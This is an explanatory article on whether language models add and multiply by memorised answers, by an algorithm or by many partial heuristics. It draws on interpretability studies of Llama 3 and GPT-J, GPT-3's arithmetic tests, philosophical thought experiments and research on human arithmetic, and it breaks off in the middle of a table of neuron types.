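# How language models do arithmetic: stored answers, an algorithm, or many heuristics at once

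## How a language model answers a sum, and how researchers look inside

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. Nobody programs it with a rule for addition, yet most current models continue "36+59=" with "95", and they do about as well on other sums of that size. Researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability try to find out how models produce such answers by examining and changing the network's internal states. Arithmetic is a good test case because every sum has one right answer and there are several quite different ways to reach it. For that reason, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used it in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* to find out whether models learn a general method or memorise their training text.

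### From "36+59=" to "95"

A language model receives text as tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary. In Meta's Llama 3 models, every whole number from 0 to 999 is a single token, as Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) note in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, so "36+59=" becomes the four tokens 36, +, 59 and =. Google's Gemma models split numbers into digits, so to answer 95 they have to produce the 9 before the 5, even though the 9 depends on the carry from the units (3+5 alone is 8).

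Inside the network each token becomes a long list of numbers, its state. A stack of layers, 32 of them in the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 8B, then updates the state at every position. Each layer adds to what is already there:

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the state after layer $\ell$, $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ is the contribution of the layer's attention heads, and $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell$ is the contribution of its feed-forward block (MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron).

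Only attention heads move information between positions, so without them nothing at "=" would depend on the numbers before it. A head at "=" takes a weighted mix of the states at earlier positions and writes a processed copy into the state at "=". If nearly all the weight falls on 36, the state at "=" then carries information about 36.

The feed-forward block works on one position at a time and transforms what the heads have brought. It consists of neurons, some 14,000 per layer in Llama 3 8B. Neuron $i$ switches on with strength

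$$H_i = \sigma(x \cdot K_i)$$

where $x$ is the incoming state, $K_i$ is a list of weights that fixes what the neuron responds to, and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. The neuron then adds $H_i V_i$ to the state, where $V_i$ is a second list of weights that fixes what it writes. Imagine a neuron that responds to sums with a result in the nineties. It would switch on for 36+59 and could write something that favours the tokens 90 to 99. Real neurons are often messier than this and respond to several unrelated things, which is why some researchers track features instead: patterns of activity, found by a separately trained tool, that each respond to one recognisable property.

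After the last layer, the model compares the state at "=" with every token in its vocabulary and gives each token a score, called the logit. Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives the probabilities, so if the logit for 95 is 2 higher than the logit for 85, 95 is about seven times as likely. The software running the model then picks the most likely token or samples one according to the probabilities. Since the layers' contributions add up (leaving aside a rescaling step), many neurons that each raise the logit for 95 slightly can have the same effect as one neuron that raises it a lot.

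Researchers have traced much of this route in Llama 3 8B. Nikankin and colleagues found that a few heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the feed-forward blocks of the middle and late layers work out the answer. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) pared the model down further and tested it on sums of three numbers. For the first 15 layers, they kept every position from receiving information about the specific numbers elsewhere in the sum. They then let the last position read the others for only two layers. The pared-down model still correctly answered 99.5% of the sums that the full model got right. The numbers apparently reach the last position within a few layers about halfway through the model, and the answer is worked out there afterwards. By the same measure, the pared-down model scored 85% on plain two-number addition, and it failed almost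 entirely on word problems.

All of this happens in a single forward pass, one run of the network that produces one token. Mamidanna and colleagues call this "mental math". A model can also write out its working. The software appends each new token to the text and runs the network again, so a line such as "6+9=15, carry 1" becomes input to later runs. The network can then read the carry from the text instead of holding it in its internal state.

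Writing out a step can help even when the step involves no arithmetic. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, tested the March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which splits long numbers into groups of three digits from the left. It splits 8302080 into 830, 208 and 0, and these groups do not line up with those of the answer. Adding commas makes the grouping run from the right, and this raised accuracy on additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers from 75.6% to 97.8%. The model did nearly as well when it received the problem without commas, copied it out with commas and then answered.

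When a model writes out its working, it at least shows a procedure, but a single forward pass shows only the answer. Asking the model afterwards how it got the answer doesn't help much. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), a review from mathematics education, points out that the question only starts another round of text generation.

### Three ways to get 95

A lookup table stores the answer to each problem separately, so nothing is calculated when a question comes. For example, a table of every sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 would have 10,000 entries, and the entry in row 36, column 59 would be 95. It would give the right answer for every sum it contains but couldn't answer any others. Extending it to numbers up to 999 would take a million entries.

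Most people learn at school to add by columns instead. To add 36 and 59, they add 6 and 9 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1, then add 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9, so the answer is 95. This is an algorithm, a fixed procedure that gives the right answer for every problem of a kind. Repeating the same few steps works for numbers of any length.

A looser way to add 36 and 59 is to combine two partial facts. A rough guess from the size of the numbers puts the sum at about 92, and a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Neither fact alone gives the answer, but the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. Each fact comes from a heuristic, a partial rule that narrows down the answer without determining it. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, use the word in much the same sense,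 for cues that predict the answer without fully implementing the correct rule. For example, when a model is asked whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer, "the larger numeral wins" favours 110 cm and "the larger unit wins" favours 1.2 m. The models they tested made most of their mistakes where such cues conflicted.

Combined heuristics can be right nearly all the time and still fail in characteristic ways. The rough guess for 36+59 has to land within 5 of the true sum, 95. If it came out at 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the answer would be wrong by ten. A pupil who adds by columns and forgets the carry also gets 85. An observer therefore can't identify the method from the wrong answer alone, and can infer even less from a right one.

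The three categories overlap somewhat. Column addition uses a small table, since the pupil presumably recalls that 6+9 is 15. The rule "ends in 6 plus ends in 9 ends in 5" could also be an entry in a table of 100 digit pairs. The categories differ in whether the answer to the whole problem comes from storage, from a complete procedure, or from partial rules that together leave only one possible answer.

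Which of these, if any, does a language model use in a single forward pass? According to an argument that goes back to OpenAI's arithmetic tests of GPT-3 in 2020, the model must be calculating its answers, because most of the test sums are absent from the training text and so it cannot be recalling them. This exclusion argument leaves out partial rules. Yet Nikankin and colleagues found individual neurons in Llama 3 that behave like partial rules, and researchers at Anthropic found separate pathways, or chains of internal steps, in Claude 3.5 Haiku for the rough size of 36+59 and for its last digit. To judge these findings, a reader needs to know what the methods behind them can establish.

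### Probing, patching and ablation

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states to predict some property of the input or the answer. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave a small Gemma model 800 three-digit additions, chosen so that it got about half of them wrong. They recorded its state at the "=" sign and trained probes to predict the first digit of the correct sum. In the late layers, the better probes were right more than 90% of the time. Even if all their misses fell on the sums that Gemma got wrong, they would still have predicted the right digit for about four in five of those sums.

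The probe might do the adding itself, so the researchers checked for this. At layer 5 of 26, probes could already read the digits of both numbers with accuracies between 88% and 100%. A probe that could add would therefore have succeeded early, but no probe could reliably give the first digit of the sum until much later layers. The researchers concluded only that the late states probably contain partial, noisy information about the correct sum, which the probe learns to clean up.

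A probe can't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, names this as a main limitation of the method, and Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, built a tiny network that illustrates it. The network adds three numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$ using three internal units, which hold $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$. The output copies the middle unit and ignores the other two. For the input 3, 4, 2, the units hold 7, 9 and 2, and the output is 9. A probe on the first unit would read off 7 without error, but setting that unit to zero leaves the output at 9. A researcher relying on the probe alone could wrongly conclude that the network first adds $i$ and $j$ and then adds $k$ to the result.

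To find out whether a model uses something, then, researchers have to change it and watch the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe one way of doing so: overwrite part of the model's internal state during a run with the corresponding state from a run on a different input. Nikankin and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on a prompt such as "21+17=" and stored its internal states. Then they ran it on "226−68=", whose answer is 158, and at a single attention head or feed-forward block they substituted the stored state. If the model now leans away from 158 and towards 38, that component passes on something that the rest of the network acts on. They measured the shift with

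$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(38)-P(38)}{P(38)} + \frac{P(158)-P^*(158)}{P^*(158)}\right]$$

where $P$ is a probability before the patch and $P^*$ the same probability after it. A patch that halves the probability of 158 and doubles that of 38 scores 1. By this measure the feed-forward blocks mattered more than the heads, and only a handful of heads mattered at all.

The choice of the second prompt limits what patching can show. "226−68=" and "21+17=" differ in both operands and the operator, so if patching a component has a large effect, researchers can't tell which of these differences the component represents. Swapping between 36+59 and 36+58 would be a much narrower test, but it would miss any component that responds the same way to both sums.

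Ablation removes part of a model's computation. In one experiment, Mamidanna and colleagues stopped the last position in Llama 3 8B from reading the numbers and operators before it, in one layer at a time. Doing this at layer 15 sharply reduced accuracy on every type of problem they tried, and doing it at layer 16 reduced accuracy on all but two types. This is good evidence that the model relies on those layers to bring the numbers together.

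Researchers can also run the reverse test, keeping only the components they think matter. Nikankin and colleagues fixed everything else at its average value and kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by the relative logit of the right answer, not the share of sums answered correctly.

The result of an ablation depends on what replaces the removed component. Setting a component to zero may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, so a wrong answer could simply reflect that disruption. Replacing the component with its average over many prompts usually disrupts the network less, but the choice of average also matters. When Mamidanna and colleagues tried four other ways of ablating the early layers, including an average over random tokens, the pared-down model got nothing right.

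In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that unchanged performance after a removal does not prove that the removed information was unused, because the model may hold a second copy or have another route to the same answer. In arithmetic, if many partial rules each raise the logit of 95 a little, switching off any one of them may have no visible effect, even though they all contribute.

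## GPT-3's arithmetic test: if the answers were not memorised, were they calculated?

In 2020, OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts). In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it on a wide range of language tasks and on arithmetic, for which nobody had specifically trained it. They asked questions in plain English, such as "What is 48 plus 76?", to see whether the model could work something out on the spot. They also checked whether GPT-3 could have memorised the answers, and the argument that it must have calculated them because it had not memorised them is based on that check.

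### The test and the search of the training text

Eight of the ten problem types were addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two, three, four or five digits. The other two were two-digit multiplication and short combinations of one-digit numbers, such as 6+(4*8). For each type, the researchers drew 2,000 random problems and accepted only exact answers. In the main version of the test, the prompt also contained solved problems as examples, a setting known as "few-shot".

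GPT-3 solved every two-digit addition and 98.9% of two-digit subtractions. With three digits, it solved 80.2% of additions and 94.2% of subtractions. Its accuracy on both fell to 25–26% with four digits and 9–10% with five. It solved 29.2% of two-digit multiplications and 21.3% of one-digit problems that combined operations. The second-largest GPT-3 model, with 13 billion parameters, solved only about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions and less than 10% of everything else.

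GPT-3 may have got its perfect score on two-digit sums by reproducing answers from its training data, which included a large part of the public web, where people have written out plenty of sums. Brown and colleagues therefore searched the training text for each of their three-digit addition problems, written either with plus and equals signs or with the word "plus", and ran a similar search for subtraction. They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3 had answered about 1,600 of the additions correctly, so exact matches could account for only about 1% of its successes. Subtraction also had fewer matches than addition but a higher score, the opposite of what we would expect if stored problems were driving the results.

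The researchers also looked at GPT-3's wrong answers. It often made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which they took as a sign that it was "actually attempting to perform the relevant computation rather than memorizing a table". They gave no count of these mistakes, and a missing carry is weak evidence of calculation because partial rules can lead to the same wrong answer. Faulty recall can too. For example, a model could answer 36+59 with 85 by recalling the answer to the similar problem 36+49.

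### The exclusion argument

Brown and colleagues made their case in a few sentences and worded it cautiously, writing only that the evidence was "suggesting" a conclusion. Spelled out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. GPT-3 correctly answers most of the three-digit additions it receives.
2. A system that answers most problems correctly either recalls the answers or calculates them.
3. GPT-3 can recall an answer only if the problem was in its training text.
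4. Almost none of the test problems were in its training text.

Conclusion: GPT-3 calculates most of its correct answers.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true. Brown and colleagues never stated the second premise, but they relied on it when they contrasted computation with a memorised table. That premise excludes the possibility that the model used partial rules.

They did gather evidence for the fourth premise, but their search could have missed a lot. It would not have found a sum with its numbers in the opposite order, or one written in a column or a spreadsheet. They also reported no search for the two-digit problems, where GPT-3 did best. There are only 10,000 of those, few enough that the web could contain nearly all of them.

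Later researchers avoided the need to search the training data. For *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023), they trained a tiny model of about 701,000 parameters from scratch to add and multiply binary numbers. There are 16,384 possible pairs of seven-digit binary numbers. The researchers trained the model on 12,288 of them and tested it on the other 4,096, so it could not have memorised the test answers. For comparison, they trained it on the same problems with random answers, which a model can learn only by memorising each one.

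*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested models on two-digit sums in a different number system, using bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. In base 11, a column carries at eleven instead of ten. 6 plus 9 is then one eleven and four left over, so 36+59 comes to 94, and a model that had only stored the ordinary answer would reply with 95. Tests like these give the fourth premise much stronger support. Even a perfect score would add no support for the second premise, because a model could be using partial rules on problems it has never seen.

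### How large the table would have to be

The argument is appealing largely because a table of sums grows so fast with the number of digits. If each number has up to $n$ digits, there are $10^n$ choices for each and $10^{2n}$ pairs.

| Digits in each number | Entries in a full table | GPT-3's accuracy on addition |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 100% |
| 3 | 1 million | 80.2% |
| 4 | 100 million | 25–26% |
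| 5 | 10 billion | 9–10% |
| 10 | $10^{20}$ | no test |

Storing 36+59 and 59+36 as one entry would halve these figures, but that makes little difference because each extra digit multiplies them by a hundred.

GPT-3's size gives a rough idea of when a full table of sums becomes impossible. Its 175 billion parameters come to 175,000 for each of the million three-digit sums and about 17 for each five-digit sum, but there are more than five six-digit sums for every parameter. Size alone therefore rules out a full table only from about six digits upwards, and GPT-3 was already getting nine out of ten five-digit sums wrong. At three digits, where it did well, a table would fit easily, so the case against recall there depends entirely on the search of the training text.

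### Block's machine and Levesque's room

Philosophers were arguing about giant tables of answers long before GPT-3. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) attacked the view that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever an interrogator types. That view was inspired by Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

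Block asks the reader to imagine a list of every conversation that two people could type in an hour. The list is enormous but finite, since only so many words fit into an hour. Programmers keep only the conversations in which one party's remarks all make sense. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second line. After the interrogator's next sentence, the machine narrows the list to conversations that begin with the three lines typed so far, and it continues this way until the hour is up.

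This machine would talk sensibly for the whole hour, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand. He concluded that the capacity to respond sensibly isn't enough for intelligence, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a claim he called psychologism. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour instead of its internal processes. Block's point is persuasive in arithmetic, at least. A complete table of three-digit sums gives exactly the same answers as a correct adding procedure, so within that range you can't tell from the answers which one produced them.

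One objection to the machine is that nobody could build it. On a rough estimate that Block discusses, an hour's conversation might run to 100 sentences, which would make $10^{1500}$ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answered that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. His answer does not help explain how a real system like GPT-3 gets its results.

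But he also made a remark that fits real machines better. People misread sentences, get bored and lose the thread, so a machine that only has to do as well as most people might get by with a fairly small store of conversations and "a bag of tricks". He had in mind a 1960s program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father" and answering with a stock question. Such a machine would neither look everything up nor reason in any serious sense.

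Levesque (2009), in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, used the size of such tables to argue in Turing's favour against John Searle's Chinese Room. In that thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese follows a book of instructions, and people outside the room take his written replies for those of a native speaker. Searle held that the man would still not understand Chinese if he memorised the whole book. Levesque thought this depends on what is in the book. Since nobody knows what a book for Chinese would have to contain, he replaced Chinese with addition.

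In Levesque's Summation Room, a person who can't add receives a list of twenty ten-digit numbers and has to return their sum. Book A, the first book he imagines, is a table. The person turns to the chapter for the first number, then to the section for the second, and so on down through twenty levels, and copies out the number printed there. Levesque agrees with Searle that this person is not adding and would not be adding even with the book memorised. But Book A would need

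$$(10^{10})^{20} = 10^{200}$$

entries, and Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about $10^{100}$. A partial table wouldn't work either. If it held $10^{20}$ of the answers, the chance that a random list was among them would be 1 in $10^{180}$.

Book B is about as long as a pamphlet. It contains a 10×10 table of single-digit sums and four short procedures. The first looks up the sum of two digits, and the second uses it to add one digit to a three-digit number. The third repeats that step to add up a column of twenty digits. The fourth works through the columns from right to left, writing down one digit for each and carrying the rest to the next. Levesque argues that a person who memorises Book B has really learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition.

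Levesque also considers a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. In his view, someone who uses it twenty times and keeps a running total is adding too, by doing column addition with a huge table for each column. But using it once to get the sum of two ten-digit numbers is only looking up an answer. He credits people with knowing how to add when their method extends easily to lists of any length, whatever the size of the table.

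Levesque also argued by exclusion. Nobody can look up the sum of twenty ten-digit numbers, so anyone who gets such sums right must take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and put the results together. If the method used no other source of information and worked for any list of numbers, Levesque would call it addition, however strange it looked. He concluded that Turing was right to care about behaviour, because simple tricks stop working once the behaviour is complex enough.

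Levesque's argument is more useful than Block's for thinking about real systems, since it concerns what can physically exist, but it doesn't transfer to GPT-3. It applies to a method that works for all numbers, like that of the person in the Summation Room, who answers correctly for any list. GPT-3 got about three out of four four-digit sums wrong, so its scores give little reason to think that it had such a method.

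### Recall and calculation in people

Psychologists have spent decades trying to tell whether people recall or calculate the answers to sums. Adults have seen every single-digit sum many times, so psychologists can't test them on new ones. Instead they time the answers, study the errors and ask people how they reached the result.

*When is working memory important for arithmetic?* (2017) describes several ways to solve even a simple sum such as 5+7. A person might recall 12 directly, break the problem into 5+5=10 and 10+2=12, or count up seven from 5. Breaking up and counting both require the person to keep track of intermediate results, whereas recall takes a single step. A second task that occupies working memory should therefore disrupt calculation more than recall.

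*Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic* summarises a classic experiment by Groen and Parkman, who timed first-graders on single-digit additions. The smaller of the two numbers best predicted how long the children took. Each extra unit in that number added about 410 milliseconds, so 8+3 took about 0.8 seconds longer than 8+1. The children apparently started from the larger number and counted up. In adults, each extra unit added only about 20 milliseconds. Groen and Parkman judged this too fast for counting and proposed that adults recall the answers.

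Groen and Parkman ruled out counting and inferred recall. Brown and colleagues made a similar argument about GPT-3, but they ruled out recall and inferred calculation.

Most psychologists accepted the conclusion about adults. Siegler and others proposed that children solve the same small sums so often that each problem becomes linked to its answer in long-term memory. Work by LeFevre, Siegler and others indicates that adults recall most simple sums but use other strategies for some. Errors can also point to recall. People are slower and less accurate on 9×8 than on 2×3. *The neural bases of the multiplication problem-size effect across countries* (2013) sets out one explanation, that people have practised the larger products less and confuse them with nearby ones. Someone trying to remember 8×6 may come up with 56 as well as 48, because both are in the same part of the multiplication table.

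Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting procedures?*, suggest a rival explanation, that adults may solve the very smallest sums by counting, which has become too fast for them to notice. They might, for example, quickly scan a mental number line. This should work only if both numbers are between 1 and 4, because a person's focus of attention holds about four items.

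Their evidence is response times that they had published with Uittenhove in 2016. When one number in a sum was 1, each extra unit in the other number added 28 milliseconds for numbers up to 4, but only 7 milliseconds above that. Among the other small sums, size had no effect on response times for totals from 7 to 10.

Chen and Campbell had reviewed this evidence in 2018 and saw no reason to abandon the view that people recall the answers. They argued that the time people take on sums with a 1 rises steadily until the total reaches 8, and that interference between similar facts in memory explains the rise. They left out totals of 9 and 10 because they thought people find these unusually easy to remember. Thevenot and Barrouillet reply that the break at 4 disappears only when those totals are left out. They add that interference should slow the other small sums too, but doesn't.

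Their article takes one side in a dispute over a few tens of milliseconds and doesn't settle it. But the 28 milliseconds they attribute to counting are close to the 20 that Groen and Parkman took as a sign of recall. If practice can make counting that fast, the speed of adults' answers can't rule it out.

Asking people doesn't settle it either, since they would not notice counting that is automatic. *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* (2023) reports that at least half of children clearly still count to solve small sums up to the age of nine, and that after ten most say they just remember the answers. They may have switched to memory, or their counting may have become automatic. The paper also reports that activity in a parietal region of the brain responds more strongly to the size of very small sums as children get older, and interprets this as evidence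 that counting becomes automatic. Still, self-reports do correspond to some differences in brain activity. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* (2023) describes a brain-imaging study of 28 adults in which the angular gyrus was most active for problems that people said they had recalled, while problems they said they had calculated activated a wider network of frontal and parietal areas.

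Dehaene and colleagues instead distinguished exact from approximate arithmetic. In their imaging studies, exact calculation produced more activity in a left frontal region and the angular gyri, while approximation produced more in parietal and other frontal areas. According to *Cognitive and Neural Differences in Exact and Approximate Arithmetic* (2025), researchers inferred that exact answers involve facts stored in memory and that estimates rely on a sense of quantity.

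If people store exact arithmetic facts in words, the language in which they learned them should matter. Cerda, Suárez-Pellicioni and colleagues note in *Arithmetic in two languages* (2024) that bilinguals are typically faster and more accurate in the language in which they learned mathematics. This advantage tends to be larger in people who know their second language less well, according to the same group's *Neural Basis of Simple Arithmetic Processing in a Native and Second Language* (2026). That fits the idea that the facts are stored in words, but people with a weak second language might also be slower to understand its number words.

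### Common numbers get better answers

A model that relies on memorised facts should do better on numbers that appear more often in its training text. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues tested this in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022). OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training text, so they used three smaller models that the research group EleutherAI had trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text. The largest was GPT-J, with six billion parameters.

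Razeghi and colleagues counted how often each whole number of up to six digits occurs in the Pile. Then they gave the models additions and multiplications in which the first number was below 100 and the second between 1 and 50. They ranked the first numbers by frequency and computed what they called the performance gap:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{most frequent } 10\%) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{least frequent } 10\%)$$

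where $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the average accuracy on problems with those numbers. A system that multiplies by a fixed, reliable procedure should have a gap near zero.

With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplications right. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher for the most frequent numbers than for the least frequent, so it can't have got more than about 22% right for the least frequent. On addition it got 88.2% right, with a gap of 16.8 points. Its accuracy on "24 times" something differed from its accuracy on "23 times" something by more than 20 points. Even the least frequent of these numbers appear on the order of millions of times in the Pile.

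The gap in multiplication grew to 89.9 points when the researchers ranked problems by how often the first number appeared within five words of the correct answer. But GPT-J showed no gap when converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero to the end of the number, and reached 99.6% accuracy with eight examples.

Razeghi and colleagues criticised the search in the GPT-3 paper. Brown and colleagues had looked for whole problems, but the accuracy of the EleutherAI models depended on how often a single number from the problem appeared in their training text. A model can still benefit on an unseen problem from what it has absorbed about the numbers in it. This undermines the inference that if a problem was not in the training text, the model worked out the answer by a general method. Razeghi and colleagues recommended that nobody claim a model can reason before showing that its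 accuracy holds up for less frequent terms. They added that even equal accuracy on more and less frequent terms would not prove that it can reason.

They also stated that they were not making a causal claim, and other explanations are possible. Frequent numbers are often small or round, and multiplying by 10 or 20 is easy with any method. Comparing 23 with 24 partly avoids this problem because they are almost the same size, but it is only one pair.

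The frequency effect also doesn't show that GPT-J uses a lookup table. To look up 23×18, a model needs to have stored 414 for that problem, and we can't tell whether it has from how often 23 occurs in the Pile. A model may instead have learned a less precise internal state for 23 than for 24, which would make both calculation and recall less accurate. Ranking problems by how often a number and the answer occur within five words of each other comes closer to measuring stored facts, but the two can occur together for many reasons unrelated to multiplication.

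Studies of people have the same difficulty. Adults are faster on sums they have practised more, but psychologists still disagree about whether practice strengthens a memory or speeds up a procedure. In a language model, more exposure to a number could do either, or it could make the partial rules for that number more accurate.

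## Llama 3: answers built from many partial rules

Researchers can only tell whether a model uses partial rules by looking inside it. Earlier researchers had found roughly where in a model arithmetic happens, but not how the model does it. Nikankin and colleagues looked inside models, mainly Llama 3 8B, to study how they add, subtract, multiply and divide. Their running example was 226−68, which the model correctly answers with 158.

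### Where the result first appears

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, ran patching experiments on four models, including GPT-J, replacing a component's output on one question with its output on another. At the last position, attention layers in the middle of the network and feed-forward blocks a little further on had a large effect. A component can have such an effect because it passes on the operands (the two numbers in the problem) or because it already holds the result. To tell which, the researchers patched between questions with different operands but the same result, such as 25+7 and 14+18. The patch should change nothing if the component holds the result, which is 32 in both questions, but it should still disturb the model if the component carries the operands.

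In GPT-J, the later feed-forward blocks at the last position accounted for 40.2% of the total feed-forward effect when the results differed, but only 4.4% when the results were the same. The pattern for the attention layers hardly changed. Stolfo and colleagues concluded that attention carries the operands to the end of the prompt, where the late feed-forward blocks produce the result. They also ranked the 4,096 output units of one late block by their effect. Half of the top 400 for questions in digits were also in the top 400 for questions in number words, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

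Very few attention heads seem to matter for arithmetic. In *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) found that fewer than 5% of the heads in Llama 2 were important for it, and that disabling the key heads and feed-forward blocks cut accuracy by around 70%. *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024) reports that switching off one particular head of the 1,024 in the original Llama 7B reduced accuracy on two-digit addition from 96.8% to 42.9%, while switching off almost any other head changed accuracy by two points or less.

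### The circuit behind 226−68

Nikankin and colleagues studied the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, EleutherAI's Pythia 6.9B, and GPT-J. They gave the models no extra training in arithmetic and no solved examples. The operands ran from 0 to 300, division ignored remainders (so 45÷4 is 11), and the answer had to be a single token. The four models differ enormously in skill:

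| Operation | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Pythia 6.9B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 97% | 97% | 30% | 23% |
| Subtraction | 96% | 99% | 4% | 9% |
| Multiplication | 84% | 99% | 27% | 46% |
| Division | 92% | 73% | 75% | 64% |

The two weaker models do well on division mainly because about half of the problems have the answer 0, which happens whenever the second number is larger than the first.

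The researchers first looked for the circuit, meaning the subset of components that performs a task. They patched 100 problems per operation, all of which the model had solved. In Llama 3 8B, three attention heads mattered for every operation. In the example, a head in layer 16 copies the 226 to the last position, one in layer 15 copies the 68, and one in layer 2 copies the minus sign. The researchers then stopped earlier heads from passing anything into the positions that these three heads read from, and the circuit worked as well as before. Each head therefore delivers information about only one token, and the model doesn't appear to combine 226 with 68 until both have reached the last position.

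By that point, neurons in the first feed-forward block have already responded to some useful numerical properties of each number token. One responds to numbers above 100, such as 226, and another to numbers ending in 8, such as 68.

To check that they had found enough of the circuit, Nikankin and colleagues fixed everything outside it at its average and divided the logit of the right answer by the highest logit of any token. This ratio, $NL$, is 1 if the right answer comes out on top and lower if it doesn't. They defined the faithfulness of a circuit $c$ as

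$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M) - NL(\emptyset)}$$

where $NL(c)$ is the ratio with only the circuit intact, $NL(M)$ the ratio for the whole model, and $NL(\emptyset)$ the ratio with every component at its average. $NL(M)$ is always 1 here, because the researchers used only problems that the model solves. A circuit that does no better than the averages alone scores 0, and one that does as well as the full model scores 1.

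The circuit in Llama 3 8B had an average faithfulness of 0.96 over the four operations, but a circuit with that score can still give a wrong answer. For example, if $NL(\emptyset)$ is 0.5 and $NL(c)$ is 0.98, faithfulness is 0.48/0.5, or 0.96, but the logit of the right answer is 2% below that of another token, which the model would most likely output instead. The score therefore shows only that the circuit carries most of the signal for the right answer.

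The researchers then used probes to find where the answer appears. For each layer and position, they trained a linear classifier to pick the right answer out of 1,000 candidates. The classifiers were highly accurate only at the last position, from layer 16 onwards. Very few attention heads matter from that layer on, so the feed-forward blocks in the second half of the network must produce the answer.

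Nikankin and colleagues patched the neurons in those blocks one at a time, ranked them by effect, and fixed the low-ranking ones at their average activation. About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. That makes about 3,200 neurons across 16 layers for each operation, and the rest of the study is about what they do.

### How a neuron acts as a rule

To see what activates a neuron, the researchers ran the model on every pair of operands and plotted the neuron's activity on a grid, with one operand along each axis. Neuron 12439 in layer 24 was active on subtraction problems with a result between 150 and 180. There are more than 4,000 such problems with operands up to 300, including 226−68.

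It may seem that a neuron could only detect this if the model had already worked out the result, but that isn't necessary. Each neuron in Llama 3 has two sets of input weights, $g$ and $u$, and multiplies the two responses:

$$H = \sigma(x \cdot g)\,(x \cdot u)$$

For example, $x \cdot g$ could equal the first operand minus the second minus 150, and $x \cdot u$ could equal 180 minus the difference between the operands. For 226−68, the two factors are 8 and 22, and the neuron is strongly active. If the difference is 100, $x \cdot g$ is −50, and the neuron stays off because $\sigma$ turns large negative numbers into roughly zero. If the difference is 200, the second factor is negative, and the neuron lowers the logits it would otherwise raise. Actual neurons may work differently, but a single neuron can evidently detect a range of results from the rough sizes of the operands.

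The researchers used the logit lens to find which number tokens each neuron promotes most. This technique applies the model's final scoring step directly to the neuron's output weights. Neuron 12439 raises the scores of numbers between 150 and 180. A neuron in the last layer that responds to additions with results around 250 most strongly raises the scores of 254, 255, 253 and 256.

No single neuron of this kind can produce 158, but several together can. Suppose ten neurons implement each of three rules that 158 satisfies: the result lies between 150 and 180, it ends in 8, and its tens digit is 5. If each neuron adds 0.5 to the logit of every number that satisfies its rule, 158 gains 15, while 168, 155 and 258 each satisfy two of the rules and gain 10. A lead of 5 makes 158 about 150 times as likely as any of them. Without the ten neurons for the tens digit, 158, 168 and 178 would be tied.

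Nikankin and colleagues named this mechanism a "bag of heuristics". They call a heuristic direct if the neuron responds to both operands and raises the scores of plausible results, as neuron 12439 does. Neurons that respond to only one operand implement indirect heuristics, and the tokens they promote are often unrelated to the result. For example, one neuron in layer 16 responds in subtraction when the second operand ends in 8, as 68 does, but it promotes 369, 271 and 761. The researchers think indirect heuristics supply information to later layers. The bag is therefore partly ordered, since an indirect heuristic has to act before the neurons that use its output.

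### Sorting the neurons into types

The researchers arrived at five types of heuristic by looking at many of these activity grids. All the examples below come from neurons in Llama 3 8B.

| Type | The neuron is active when | Example |
|---|---|---|
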